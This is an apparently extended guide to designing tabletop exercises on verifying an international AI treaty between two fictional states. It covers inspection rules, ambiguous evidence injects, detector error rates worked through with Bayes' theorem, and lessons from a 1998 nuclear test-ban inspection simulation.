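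That was a real discovery, and it took far fewer resources than an exercise. But a writer controls both governments. Turner and Kokotajlo themselves warn that people who write policy proposals tend to forget that countries in an agreement will look for ways out of it. In Plan A, the United States makes only good choices because the writers decided it would. Alexander says they tried to make China behave believably, and they think China would sign because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. It is harder to know whether an American government would let Chinese auditors into its data centers, and the plan assumes that it would.

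The AI Futures Project admits to much uncertainty, and its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) asks for more research on covert projects, on devices that would restrict a data center to running finished models, and on how the Chinese Communist Party would see such a deal. Alexander calls the agreement "trustless" because it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the standards of evidence. He adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and power shift. Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the deal only lets each government see what the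 other is doing, and that which training practices they then ban would still depend on bargaining power.

The AI Futures Project's plan puts the chance that a covert Chinese project succeeds in its scenario at under 10 percent, and treats cheating as not worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain by signing and cheating even if the covert project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States down. An organiser could test this fairly easily by giving State B's team a private option to leave some chips out of its declaration, and recording whether the team uses it and which inspection rights it then tries to remove from the text.

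### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions, but experts could not always tell a test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. According to a second War on the Rocks article, on the lessons of arms control for AI, Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

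Neither figure came from a technical calculation, and a calculation could not have settled the matter. To see why, suppose that instruments record 50 unexplained tremors a year (an invented figure), and that inspectors choose which ones to visit at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. The chance of catching at least one secret test is then as follows.

| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
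|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 2 | 12% | 26% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

A seismologist could make these numbers more accurate. Real inspectors would raise the odds by starting with the most suspicious tremors, though they might also miss a well-hidden test, which would lower the odds. But the table does not show what chance of detection is high enough. A government that believes one secret test would change little may accept three visits, because a rival that needs ten tests will probably get caught within a year or two. If it fears a single test, even seven visits will seem too few. It also has to consider what would happen after the other side was caught, since even a small chance of exposure may deter a state with a lot to lose.

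The visits offered the inspecting side reassurance but also a chance to spy on the other, a problem that the War on the Rocks article predicts AI will make worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise lists leaks of sensitive information through verification among the agreement's drawbacks for the United States. So each government in 1963 had to judge how much doubt and how much exposure it could accept, a judgement that specialists could inform but only political leaders could make.

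The parties did not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection. State A and State B might similarly agree to declare new data centers, which satellites can see, but leave training runs out of the treaty because they cannot agree on who may enter the buildings. An organiser should allow for this result, since a team that avoids inspections by dropping an obligation also shows how much verification it is willing to accept.

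### Writing instructions that leave the demand open

An organiser who wants to know how much verification a team will demand has to leave that demand out of its instructions. The briefing still needs to give the team reasons to care. Instead of saying that the legislature expects strict verification, it can describe the legislature and let the players work out what would satisfy it. State A's briefing for the running case might contain these facts:

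- The legislature has 100 members, and the treaty needs 67 votes. Of the members, 55 will support any treaty and 20 will oppose any treaty. Another 13 mainly fear that State B will cheat, and the remaining 12 mainly fear foreign inspectors in the data centers of their districts.
- Without a treaty, State A expects to stay a year ahead of State B in AI.
- Every right to inspect is mutual. A visitor will learn roughly how many chips a building holds and may learn which of them work for the armed forces.

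The team needs 12 more votes. It can get them by promising strong inspections to the members who fear cheating, or weak ones to the members who fear inspectors. Either approach wins enough votes, so the players can choose between them. In April the US delegation had to satisfy both Congress and industry, which is realistic but leaves little choice to observe.

The organiser should then change one fact between sessions. In half of them, the briefing could say that State B will catch up within six months if there is no treaty. Everything else should stay the same, including State B's attitude to a deal, so that the comparison avoids the weakness of the two AI Futures games. If the arithmetic above is right, teams that expect to stay ahead will ask for more inspections or refuse the treaty more often.

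The draft treaty should not suggest an answer either. A draft that proposes five inspections a year will pull both sides towards five. It would be better to leave blanks for the number of inspections, the days of notice and the records that inspectors may read. Before and after the talks, each team should privately write down what it wants, the least it would accept, and why. Without these notes, an observer who sees State A settle for four inspections can't know whether it wanted four or wanted ten and bargained badly.

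Two and a half hours was too short for a whole treaty but may be enough for one inspection article. The chair can keep order and manage the time but should not propose compromises, because the final number may then reflect the chair's judgment instead of the players'. A note-taker should record who made each proposal. The players should also know from the start that they will play a later session under the text they agree on. Otherwise they will have no reason to hold back when they grant or demand inspection rights.

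Open instructions make the negotiation less realistic, because real delegations arrive with orders. Organisers who mainly want to train diplomats can reasonably keep the orders, as Erath did. Those who want to study how much verification teams demand should remove the orders and use fictional states, since players who represent the United States will tend to adopt its familiar position on verification even if the briefing omits it. Former arms-control officials may do this whichever state they play, but their private notes will at least show whether they can give a reason for the number they wrote down.

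## Giving the teams ambiguous evidence

Once the treaty is in force, the control team has to give State A a reason to suspect State B. The easy way is to give State A's cabinet a note saying that intelligence suggests State B may be training an undeclared model. But this note is ambiguous only because it leaves out details. Someone will ask what the intelligence consists of, and the control team will have to invent an answer on the spot, which will probably push the players toward one conclusion.

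Real evidence is unclear for reasons an expert could explain. A satellite cannot photograph what a chip is computing, and an engineer knows her own project better than her colleagues' projects. A good inject therefore names its source and states what the source could not observe. To write one, the control team can work out what the source would have recorded under each version of the truth it might use, then choose a reading that at least one innocent version and one guilty version could have produced. It can also prepare answers to obvious follow-up questions for each version, so that a team that asks good questions gets closer to the truth.

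RAND has run a game about a crisis over doubtful claims of AI progress, and engineers have tested monitoring methods in small trials and simulations. The injects for State A and State B, and the calculations based on them, rest on argument and have not been tried in an exercise.

### What players wanted to know in Two Moonshots

In all six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots, the players first had to weigh the intelligence reports of China's 12-month AGI programme. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked the US government for direct support. Its system had crossed a performance threshold that the company claimed amounted to AGI. The committee had only claims to judge, namely that China's schedule was realistic and that the company had built AGI. By contrast, Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues reported, began with an attack that had already happened.

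According to Predd and colleagues, the players recognised that they would have to decide whether such technical claims were true. They wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Girven, also at RAND, lists credible technical verification first among the needs that came up across the six runs.

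The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had, which depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who expected whoever reached it first to gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. Those who worried more about the risks to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players could therefore give opposite advice after reading the same briefing, even if they agreed about what the company had built.

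People in a hurry may accept weaker evidence, but the players formed their own views of the time available, and those who felt most hurried may have been the most hawkish to begin with. An organiser could test whether time pressure has this effect by giving two groups the same evidence and telling one that State B's run will finish in ten days and the other that it will take three months.

The exercise shows that players demanded verification, even of a claim by an American company whose staff the government could simply have questioned, but not how much evidence would have been enough. The scenario included no treaty, so China had no duty to declare its programme, and the players had no right to an inspection that they could choose to use or withhold.

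The two RAND accounts also differ on how the players learn of China's programme. In Girven's account China announces it, while in the after-action report American intelligence reports it to the players. This matters to anyone writing injects, because players can doubt whether an announced plan will work, but if they learn of it from intelligence, they can also doubt whether it exists.

### Unexplained power use

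For the running case, an inject about electricity might read:

> Thermal images suggest that the load at State B's largest commercial cloud facility rose in March from about 15 megawatts to between 45 and 70, and stayed there until June. The analysts are confident that the load rose but unsure by how much.

The innocent explanation is a large new customer, and the guilty one is an undeclared run. Heat images can't separate the two.

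A meter on the power cable would reveal more. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that answer customers' questions have no common rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught it in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without training. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

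These figures come from simulated power data. Published measurements support the simulation of training. The false-alarm rate, however, depends on the simulation of ordinary customer traffic, which the researchers built themselves and have not checked against a real facility.

A regular rhythm is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their method detects a repeating schedule, and that innocent work can repeat too. Evaluating a model on a huge batch of test questions may produce a similar cycle. The hardware may also produce one. On a single chip, the researchers measured a slow oscillation from the chip's own power management whenever the load varied. They suggest that inspectors keep a list of each facility's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Compiling that list would require examining the hardware, so State B would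 have had to agree to an examination long before the dispute.

The detector cannot measure the size of a training run, so State A may learn that the site was training something and still not know whether the run was large enough to break the treaty. To find out, it would need invoices and job logs that give the length and size of each run. If the chips really served customers, State B should be able to show three months of bills that roughly match the number of chips, and the customers should have the same figures in their own books.

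### A record that does not match

Monitoring devices inside the data center would seem to produce evidence that is harder to dispute. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices on the network cables that turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data change. State A would receive only the codes, and State B would keep the data. Later, State A would pick some codes at random, and State B would have to feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers in its own facility. Those computers would check the data against the codes and re-run the computation to see whether it gave the recorded output.

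If State B cannot produce the data, or the data do not fit the code, it has failed the check. A re-run that gives the wrong output is harder to interpret, and makes a better inject:

> One of the 1,000 samples checked on 14 May gave a different output when the computers re-ran it. The sample came from Hall 3.

A software update may have changed the order in which the chips add numbers, which can alter the rounding and then the output. A cosmic ray can also change the output by flipping a single bit. Or the log may describe a job for a customer when the chips in Hall 3 were actually doing something else.

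The mismatch alone does not identify its cause. Cankaya warns that the system will deter very little if a cheating state can pass off each anomaly as a malfunction, and that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the other state treats every bug as a breach. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand, so that both states know its usual faults and their causes, and agreeing on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya does not design those steps in the draft, but asks readers how to satisfy both parties and what can be learned from experience with nuclear, chemical and biological verification. An organiser could ask the players the same questions and have State A and State B write the procedure before any device fails.

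The two states can re-run the same sample on different machines and check whether the failures follow a software version or a particular hall. They can also compare the number of failures with what they would expect from an honest site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest site fails one check in 100,000 and undergoes 1,000 checks a day. It will fail about four times a year, and about once every four years it will have a quarter with three or more failures, which would look suspicious. If State A monitors 20 such sites, it should expect about five of these quarters a year even if nobody is cheating. The control team should give players a site's record of past failures when they ask for it, because a single mismatch means almost nothing without it.

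State B may respond by accusing State A. An inspecting side could rig its device to produce faults that leak small amounts of secret information, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they become suspicious. If the mismatches exceed that number, State B can blame State A's equipment, and the control team needs to have decided beforehand whether State B is right.

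A simpler device would record only how much data moves between servers. In a test with four chips in two servers, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, found that training moved about a gigabyte a second between the servers, while answering questions moved about 10 kilobytes. They set the limit between these, at one megabyte a second. But loading a model onto the chips, which a company must do before serving anyone, briefly exceeded the limit, so State B could trigger an alert just by starting up a declared model. This case is easy to clear up, since loading is brief and the data flow in only one direction. Image generation stayed under the limit, but its peaks of around 700 kilobytes a second came closer to causing a lasting problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a stricter limit would be harder to get around but would risk more false positives,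 and they did not measure how often those would occur.

### A whistleblower's claim

The engineer who has left the company can be perfectly honest and still leave State A unsure. Her inject might read:

> A former engineer says that the company trained "one big model" from 1 March to 15 June on "most of the building". She worked on another project and saw the schedule on a shared screen.

In the guilty version she is right, and in the innocent version she was misled because the small, legal tests appeared on the screen under one project name. The control team could instead have her lie out of a grudge, but an honest mistake works better because players can't settle the question by judging her character.

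They can estimate the size of the run instead. The dates cover 107 days. In that time, 20,000 chips would perform 7.4 × 10^25 calculations, which State B would not have to declare. All 30,000 chips in the building would perform 1.1 × 10^26, which it would have to declare. The threshold falls at about 27,000 chips, and "most of the building" could mean more or fewer than that, so everything she says may be true even if State B has not broken the treaty.

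A team that notices this will ask her how many chips the screen showed. It should also ask whether each job continued from the last saved copy of the model or started afresh, since jobs in one long run pick up from the last copy and separate tests usually don't. The team may learn that only a few people had access to that screen, so quoting her in an inspection request would identify her.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective because they have strong precedents and can shed light on many kinds of claim, including how a company develops its models. This judgement of usefulness doesn't include an error rate, so an organiser who wants to tell players how often informants are wrong will probably have to invent the figure.

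### How far an alarm should change State A's mind

The following numbers are invented. Let one case be a single data center that State A monitors for three months. There is a violation in 2 percent of cases. The alarm sounds in 90 percent of the cases with a violation and in 5 percent of the innocent ones. After an alarm, inspectors visit. They find a real violation 70 percent of the time and never report one that did not happen. In 10,000 cases, this gives:

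| | Violation | No violation | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| The alarm sounds | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Inspectors then find nothing | 54 | 490 | 10% |

The calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. After the alarm, the chance of a violation is (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 0.018 / 0.067, which is about 27 percent. After a visit that finds nothing, it falls to (0.018 × 0.30) / (0.018 × 0.30 + 0.049), or about 10 percent.

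Nearly three in four alarms are false, even though the detector is quite good, because innocent cases far outnumber guilty ones. The last row is harder to accept because, even after State B has admitted the inspectors and they have found nothing, State A has reason to think a violation five times as likely as it seemed before the alarm. State A's players may call the visit a failure, and State B's players may wonder why they agreed to it, but the visit lowered the probability of a violation from 27 percent to 10 percent.

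Inspectors would have to find over 94 percent of violations, missing no more than 5 in 90, for a clean visit to cancel the alarm completely. A second visit as good as the first would lower the chance of a violation to about 3 percent, but only if the two visits' mistakes were independent. Inspectors who return to the same rooms with the same instruments will tend to miss the same things. Whether 10 percent is low enough to drop the matter is a political question.

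Published tests suggest that the invented error rates are not too optimistic, at least when nobody is trying to deceive the monitor. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) taught software to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. On undisguised jobs, it caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other jobs. With these rates in place of the invented ones, an alarm raises the chance of a violation from 2 percent to about 40 percent, so the alarm is still more likely to be false than true.

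The software was less accurate on new kinds of chip. Software trained on one type of data center chip stayed above 90 percent accurate on another, but software trained on consumer cards was often wrong more than half the time on data center chips. All the chips came from Nvidia, so if State B uses chips of its own design, State A doesn't know its detector's error rates, and a careful exercise designer would state this in the inject. Rahman and Tajdari also note that users can adjust the sensitivity. A regulator may want to catch every run and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would rather not flag its legitimate customers. State A and State B would disagree in the same way, so the treaty text should specify the setting.

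Organisers who borrow a figure from a study have to check what it measures. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97 percent accuracy in using a single chip's power draw to distinguish training, the use of finished models and non-AI work. A single accuracy figure combines missed violations with false alarms, and organisers need separate rates for the calculation. The 1 percent false-alarm rate in the power-meter study applies to each five minutes of readings. With 288 such periods in a day, an innocent site would set off the detector about three times a day, or some 260 times in three months. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining results over a longer time, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. A player told only that the false-alarm rate is 1 percent will almost certainly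 misjudge the evidence.

Several signs together can be much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. In the invented example, the alarm is 18 times as likely when there is a violation as when there is none. Suppose the engineer's claim is three times as likely when there is a violation. If she came forward without knowing about the alarm, the two together raise the chance of a violation to 52 percent. If she came forward because a newspaper had reported the alarm, and the story shaped what she remembers, her claim adds little and the chance stays near 27 percent. The control team should decide before play why she came forward, and wait to see whether anyone asks.

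To learn how players weigh all this, the organiser can have each of them privately write down the chance of a violation before the alarm, after it, and after the inspectors' report. Players who come to an exercise on treaty violations expect to find one, so few will start near 2 percent. If every session opens with an alarm and the organiser makes "no violation" the truth in half the sessions, half of the alarms are real, which is nearly twice the share in the table. An even split still suits an organiser who can run only a few sessions and needs to observe enough with and without a violation. An organiser who wants to compare the players' estimates with the arithmetic should choose a violation in about one session in four and include the treaty's past record in the briefing, for example that 4 of 15 earlier alarms proved real. This more or less tells the players the odds, but without it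 they have no sound basis for an estimate.

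## Demanding and carrying out a challenge inspection

State A now has an alarm that it can't explain. On the invented figures used earlier, there is a 27 percent chance that State B has broken the treaty. State A can ask for an inspection. No published exercise has covered this step in an AI dispute. Two arms control treaties and one draft AI agreement contain rules for such inspections, and in 1998 American and Russian experts simulated two inspections for secret nuclear tests. It is debatable how much of this applies to a data center.

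### Rules to settle before play

Both teams need a page of rules before the session. It should cover who may request an inspection, what evidence a request needs, who can block it, how much notice the host gets, who the inspectors are, how many visits are allowed and what a refusal means. If the organiser has not settled who can block a request, for example, they will have to do so mid-session, when the decision will favour one team.

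Exercise designers can borrow rules from three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included challenge inspections in Article X of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and modelled them on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules are in *Article IX*. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* calls its version an on-site inspection. It has been open for signature since 1996 but has not yet entered into force, according to *Text of the Treaty*, a page from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to carry it out. Each text has an Executive Council, a small group of member states that rules on requests, and a Director-General who heads the permanent staff.

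| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any party; the council may also propose a visit | Any party | Any party |
| Evidence | Credible information about dangerous AI activities | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring network or from national technical means |
| Vote | All council members must agree | Inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours | At least 30 of 51 council members must approve within 96 hours |
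| May the accused state vote? | Yes, if it sits on the council | No | No |
| Notice | Access within 24 hours of the council's call | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | At least 24 hours before the team reaches the country, which must be within six days of the request |
| Inspectors | Officials whom both the accuser and the accused have approved | A team that the Director-General picks | A team that the Director-General picks |
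| Number of visits | 20 a year in one party's territory | No yearly limit | No yearly limit, but never two at once in one state |
| Refusal | Host must grant access; Article X names no penalty | Host must admit the team but may shield secrets | Host must admit the team but may restrict access |

The voting rule makes the biggest difference. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it. The test-ban treaty requires a vote in favor, so 22 members can prevent an inspection by not voting for it. The MIRI draft requires consensus on a council that begins with two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. *Article X*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, has a slightly different version of the draft in which a majority is enough. That would help only on a larger council, because a majority of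 two members is both of them.

MIRI gives the two countries this power because no AI agreement would work without them, and it expects each to keep checking the other with its own intelligence services. In an exercise, though, the rule would let State B block the inspection. The running case works better with three neutral states on the council, played by the control team, and with the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

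The evidence rule determines whether the engineer's account can justify a request for an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, a request has to rest on technical information, so her account could not support one by itself. The MIRI draft encourages informants to come forward by banning retaliation against them, offering them asylum and requiring confidential channels for their reports. But it also requires the treaty's technical staff to pass everything they receive, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If one of those two is the accused, the engineer's account could go to the government she is informing on. The draft also requires the staff to protect informants' identities, so an organiser who borrows its rules has to decide which duty comes first.

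A chemical weapons inspection team may land 12 hours after the host learns of it, but the convention's annex then gives the host up to 108 hours before it must let the team into the site. The MIRI draft allows only 24 hours, during which officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. These measures would catch someone driving away with a truckload of chips, but they wouldn't stop a technician from deleting a log at his desk.

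When only two states were involved, they have mostly sent their own inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, counted 99 arrangements for verifying compliance in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two states, the parties inspected each other. But international bodies conducted 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, although they handled only 21 percent of all arrangements. Chennery and his colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most between adversaries. The sample is small, and the challenge inspections are concentrated in treaties with many members, which tend to have an international inspectorate anyway. Still, the pattern supports giving State A and State B a treaty body to carry out the inspections, even though a treaty between two states would normally do without one.

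Inspectorates may also struggle to recruit experts. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer who works on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Under the MIRI draft, State B could also reject everyone on the list who has ever run a large training job. If an organiser casts leading engineers as the inspectors, inspections will therefore probably work better in the exercise than they would in practice.

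All three texts oblige the host to admit inspectors, but a host can still refuse, and players should be free to do so. The simplest rule for the running case is that a refusal breaches the duty to admit inspectors but doesn't prove that the training run happened. How much a refusal should raise State A's suspicion depends on how often innocent hosts refuse. Suppose that guilty hosts refuse half the time and innocent ones one time in ten. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation from 27 percent to about 65 percent. If innocent hosts refuse just as often as guilty ones, because they all have military customers in the building, the chance stays at 27 percent.

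### A right that nobody uses

No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, though there have been occasions to do so. On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack struck the Syrian town of Douma, and a week later a US-led coalition bombed targets in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and that one of the sites it bombed was a questionable target.

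The voting rule can't explain why no government demanded a challenge inspection of Syria, since Syria's allies would have needed 31 votes to stop one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest instead that governments don't use the procedure when the violator's patron is a great power. This is plausible even where the patron can't block the inspection. The patron can punish the accuser in another negotiation, and it can shield the violator from the consequences that should follow the inspectors' report. A government that expects no consequences has little reason to demand an inspection.

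State A also has reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. A request that uses the engineer's account could expose her, and one that omits it would rest on a heat image that an ordinary customer's computing could explain. If the inspectors find nothing, State A should still think there is a 10 percent chance of a violation, but State B will say publicly that it has been cleared. The council may also ask whether State A abused its right to request inspections. Under the chemical convention, the council can consider making a state that abused this right bear some of the costs, and under the test-ban treaty, that treaty's council can suspend a state's right to request inspections. State B may also respond by requesting an inspection of State A, which has data centers it would rather not open.

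The accuser suffers these harms immediately, while the benefit of a working treaty is shared by everyone and comes later. A team might therefore delay requesting an inspection even when it is fairly sure of a violation. An organiser can test this by having each State A player write down, before any discussion, how likely a violation would have to be for them to file a request. In half the sessions, the briefing could add that the request will probably expose the engineer. If the figure is higher in those sessions, State A's players are protecting a source. If it is high in both sets of sessions, something else is making them reluctant, and the organiser can ask what it is.

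### Letting the alarm make the request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain anomalies in AI computing trigger a challenge inspection automatically, rather than leaving the decision to governments, so that no state has to accuse another. A new inspectorate would monitor AI computing continuously through power-grid data, chip export records, cloud-use patterns and any measurements companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and others when something looked wrong or a party asked. The proposal came out of a two-day research sprint that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held online in April 2026, with about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students.

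Automatic triggers would remove much of what makes State A hesitate. It would not have to name a source or start a dispute, and State B could admit the inspectors without seeming to concede anything. The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The Uppsala data describe only what treaties provide for, though they show that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other, which suits a system built on continuous monitoring. The blog post gives no count of the cases in which governments kept quiet, so it can't show how much automatic triggers would have changed.

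False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose State B has 100 data centers and the treaty body reviews each one every three months, or 400 reviews a year. With the invented error rates used earlier, 8 of the 400 involve a violation, and the alarm catches about 7 of them. It also goes off at about 20 innocent sites. If inspectors visit after every alarm, they will make about 27 visits a year, more than the 20 the MIRI draft would allow, and will find nothing on roughly three in four.

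The treaty could require alarms from two separate instruments before a visit. If each has the same error rates and their mistakes are independent, visits fall to seven or eight a year, nearly all to guilty sites, and the system misses one or two violations, compared with about one for a single alarm. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a large batch of innocent test questions that resembles training in power readings may well resemble it in network traffic too.

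State B could also exploit a yearly limit by deliberately setting off alarms with harmless jobs, so that the inspectors use up their 20 visits by August, and then starting the real run in September. Raising the limit would give State B's companies some reason to complain about constant inspections.

A better rule would have the alarm first require the site to hand over job records and bills within a few days. Inspectors would come only if these failed to explain the anomaly. Most false alarms would then mean only some paperwork for the host, and a state could still request a visit based on evidence that no instrument can collect, such as the engineer's. Politics would still play a part, because State A and State B would have to negotiate the alarm's settings, and State B could still refuse to admit the inspectors. An organiser could compare the systems by giving different groups the same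 evidence, making the visit automatic in some sessions and having State A request it in others, and seeing whether State B's team treats the inspectors differently.

### Snezhinsk, October 1998

From 19 to 24 October 1998, American and Russian specialists met in Snezhinsk, a closed Russian city with a nuclear weapons laboratory, to simulate two inspections under the test-ban treaty. They wanted to see how an inspection team makes decisions, which parts of the treaty were unclear, and whether a tabletop exercise could help answer those questions. They described the exercise in the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Joint Contribution on the Lessons Learned* (2001).

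In the first scenario, the Russians wrote the story, ran the game and played the host country while the Americans inspected. They swapped roles for the second. Two evaluators from each country watched both. Each scenario covered the first 25 days of an inspection, after which the treaty requires the inspectors to send the council a progress report. The organisers left out most of the practical difficulties, such as bad weather, and concentrated on where the inspectors put their instruments and how they interpreted the results.

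The players did not act out the request, because the control teams had written the whole correspondence beforehand. It is a good model for a realistic file to hand to players. In the Russian story, State X asks about a seismic event of about magnitude 4 in State Y. State Y replies within two days that a mine set off 500 tons of ordinary explosives to test a cheaper way of crushing rock. State X finds the tremor too strong for that and adds that the sound wave was about as weak as those from earlier blasts of 100 tons. State Y blames the weather for the weak sound and says that its experts are still studying the tremor. It explains that it did not announce the explosion in advance because environmental protesters might have interfered. The mock council approves the inspection by 31 votes to 11, with 5 abstentions.

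The American story is similar. A tremor of magnitude 3.6 occurs in a country called Pacifica. Pacifica suggests that a coal mine detonated all its charges at once by mistake, or that the tremor was an aftershock of an earthquake weeks before. Its neighbour Atlantia believes neither explanation, and the council approves an inspection by 32 votes to 11, with 3 abstentions. The treaty requires 30 votes, so the requests in both stories passed narrowly. It would have been interesting to see players try to assemble those majorities.

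#### Two ways to search a thousand square kilometres

The American inspectors first looked at the places they found most suspicious. They reasoned that testing a bomb underground requires hauling in huge amounts of material, so they largely ignored areas without good roads. They flew over odd symbols on the map, visited the mines and a store for radioactive waste, and put two or three seismic sensors at each of five sites, none of which was the right one. On days three and four the sensors recorded 84 events, but only one of them appeared at more than one station. The rest were local noise, such as heavy machinery. Once the Americans understood this, they counted only events that several stations had recorded, noticed a cluster in one part of the area and moved about 15 sensors there. On day 15 a gas sample contained argon-37, a radioactive gas that almost nothing except a nuclear explosion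 produces. They located the explosion to within 400 metres.

The Russians had also prepared a decoy that looked like installations at the old Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Some details didn't match how people really carry out tests, so the Americans took a gamble and gave it only a quick look, which saved them time.

When the Russians inspected, they assumed that the map might be incomplete and searched everything. On days two and three they placed all 30 seismic sensors 4 kilometres apart in a grid, starting in a valley of loose sediment, where aftershocks fade fastest. They detected aftershocks from the explosion almost at once but struggled to tell how deep the source was. They ignored a nuclear reactor that the Americans had included as a distraction just outside the inspection area. By day 21 they too had found argon-37.

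Both methods worked, and the evaluators did not declare either one better. The Russian grid suited open desert and would have been hard to lay out in the forests and swamps of the Russian scenario. The exercise also left open whether inspectors who have found something suspicious should concentrate on it or go on covering the rest of the area, a question that applies to any search.

#### What the treaty left unclear

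The treaty allows 12 hours of flight over the area. The Americans wanted to spread these over several days, so that what they learned on the ground could guide the next flight. One evaluator objected that no nation would accept short flights for weeks, and another said that the treaty's drafters had meant the flights to be finished early. It was also unclear when the 12 hours start to count. When the Russians, as inspectors, asked to use their remaining hours, the American hosts replied that the helicopter was unavailable for a few days. The hosts would have offered a plane if the Russians had insisted, but they didn't.

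Other gaps were smaller. The host may provide its own camera operator, but the inspectors wanted to film and take still photographs at the same time, and it was uncertain how many people could be on board. The Russians brought a mobile laboratory that was not on any list of approved equipment, and the Americans let them use it. As hosts, the Russians took the full 36 hours to examine the American equipment on arrival and generally refused anything that the treaty did not expressly permit. The Americans waived most of their own examination time. The two sides had different views of the equipment check's purpose.

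An AI treaty would have the same problem with a phrase like "twelve hours of access to training logs". The inspectors would want the clock stopped while a large file was copying, and the host would ask whether twelve inspectors reading for an hour used up the allowance.

#### What both sides learned about exercises

The most useful lesson for an AI exercise is that inspectors can mistake practical delays for evidence of cheating. The American data team sometimes had real difficulty producing results on time, and the Russian inspectors thought the American hosts were stalling. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's document recommends a control team separate from both the host and the inspectors, which neither scenario had.

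The sides had also agreed on rules that they unknowingly understood differently. The Americans expected the data to exclude noise from passing vehicles, but the Russians had deliberately left it in. Nobody told the Russians that the American software gave a depth of zero for any event detected by fewer than three sensors, so they drew conclusions from a meaningless figure. The US team received a map with no legend or scale. Both sides recommended putting every agreement in writing and rehearsing with mock data some weeks beforehand.

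Each 25-day inspection took about two and a half days to play. Players hurried through the simulated days instead of thinking about what they had found, so the evaluators recommended at least four days of play. Photographs of the terrain led players to ask about details that had nothing to do with the scenario. Short descriptions with simple diagrams went faster.

Two limits matter more for anyone relying on the results. The first is that both hosts were guilty, and in both scenarios gas reached the surface much sooner than it might in reality, where it could take months, so the inspectors were certain to find proof if they looked in the right place. The two sides recognized this problem and suggested leaving argon-37 out of later exercises. But nobody at Snezhinsk had to write a report on an innocent country, or on a guilty one that had left no trace. The second limit is that the hosts were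 cooperative. The evaluators wanted future hosts to be more obstructive and to include lying witnesses.

### State A asks to come in

Suppose that State A and State B play under rules taken mostly from the MIRI draft, with three neutral states voting on the council. State A raises its concern on day 0, and State B has five days to explain. State A requests an inspection on day 6. The draft sets no deadline for the council, which takes three days to decide in this session. Inspectors enter on day 10.

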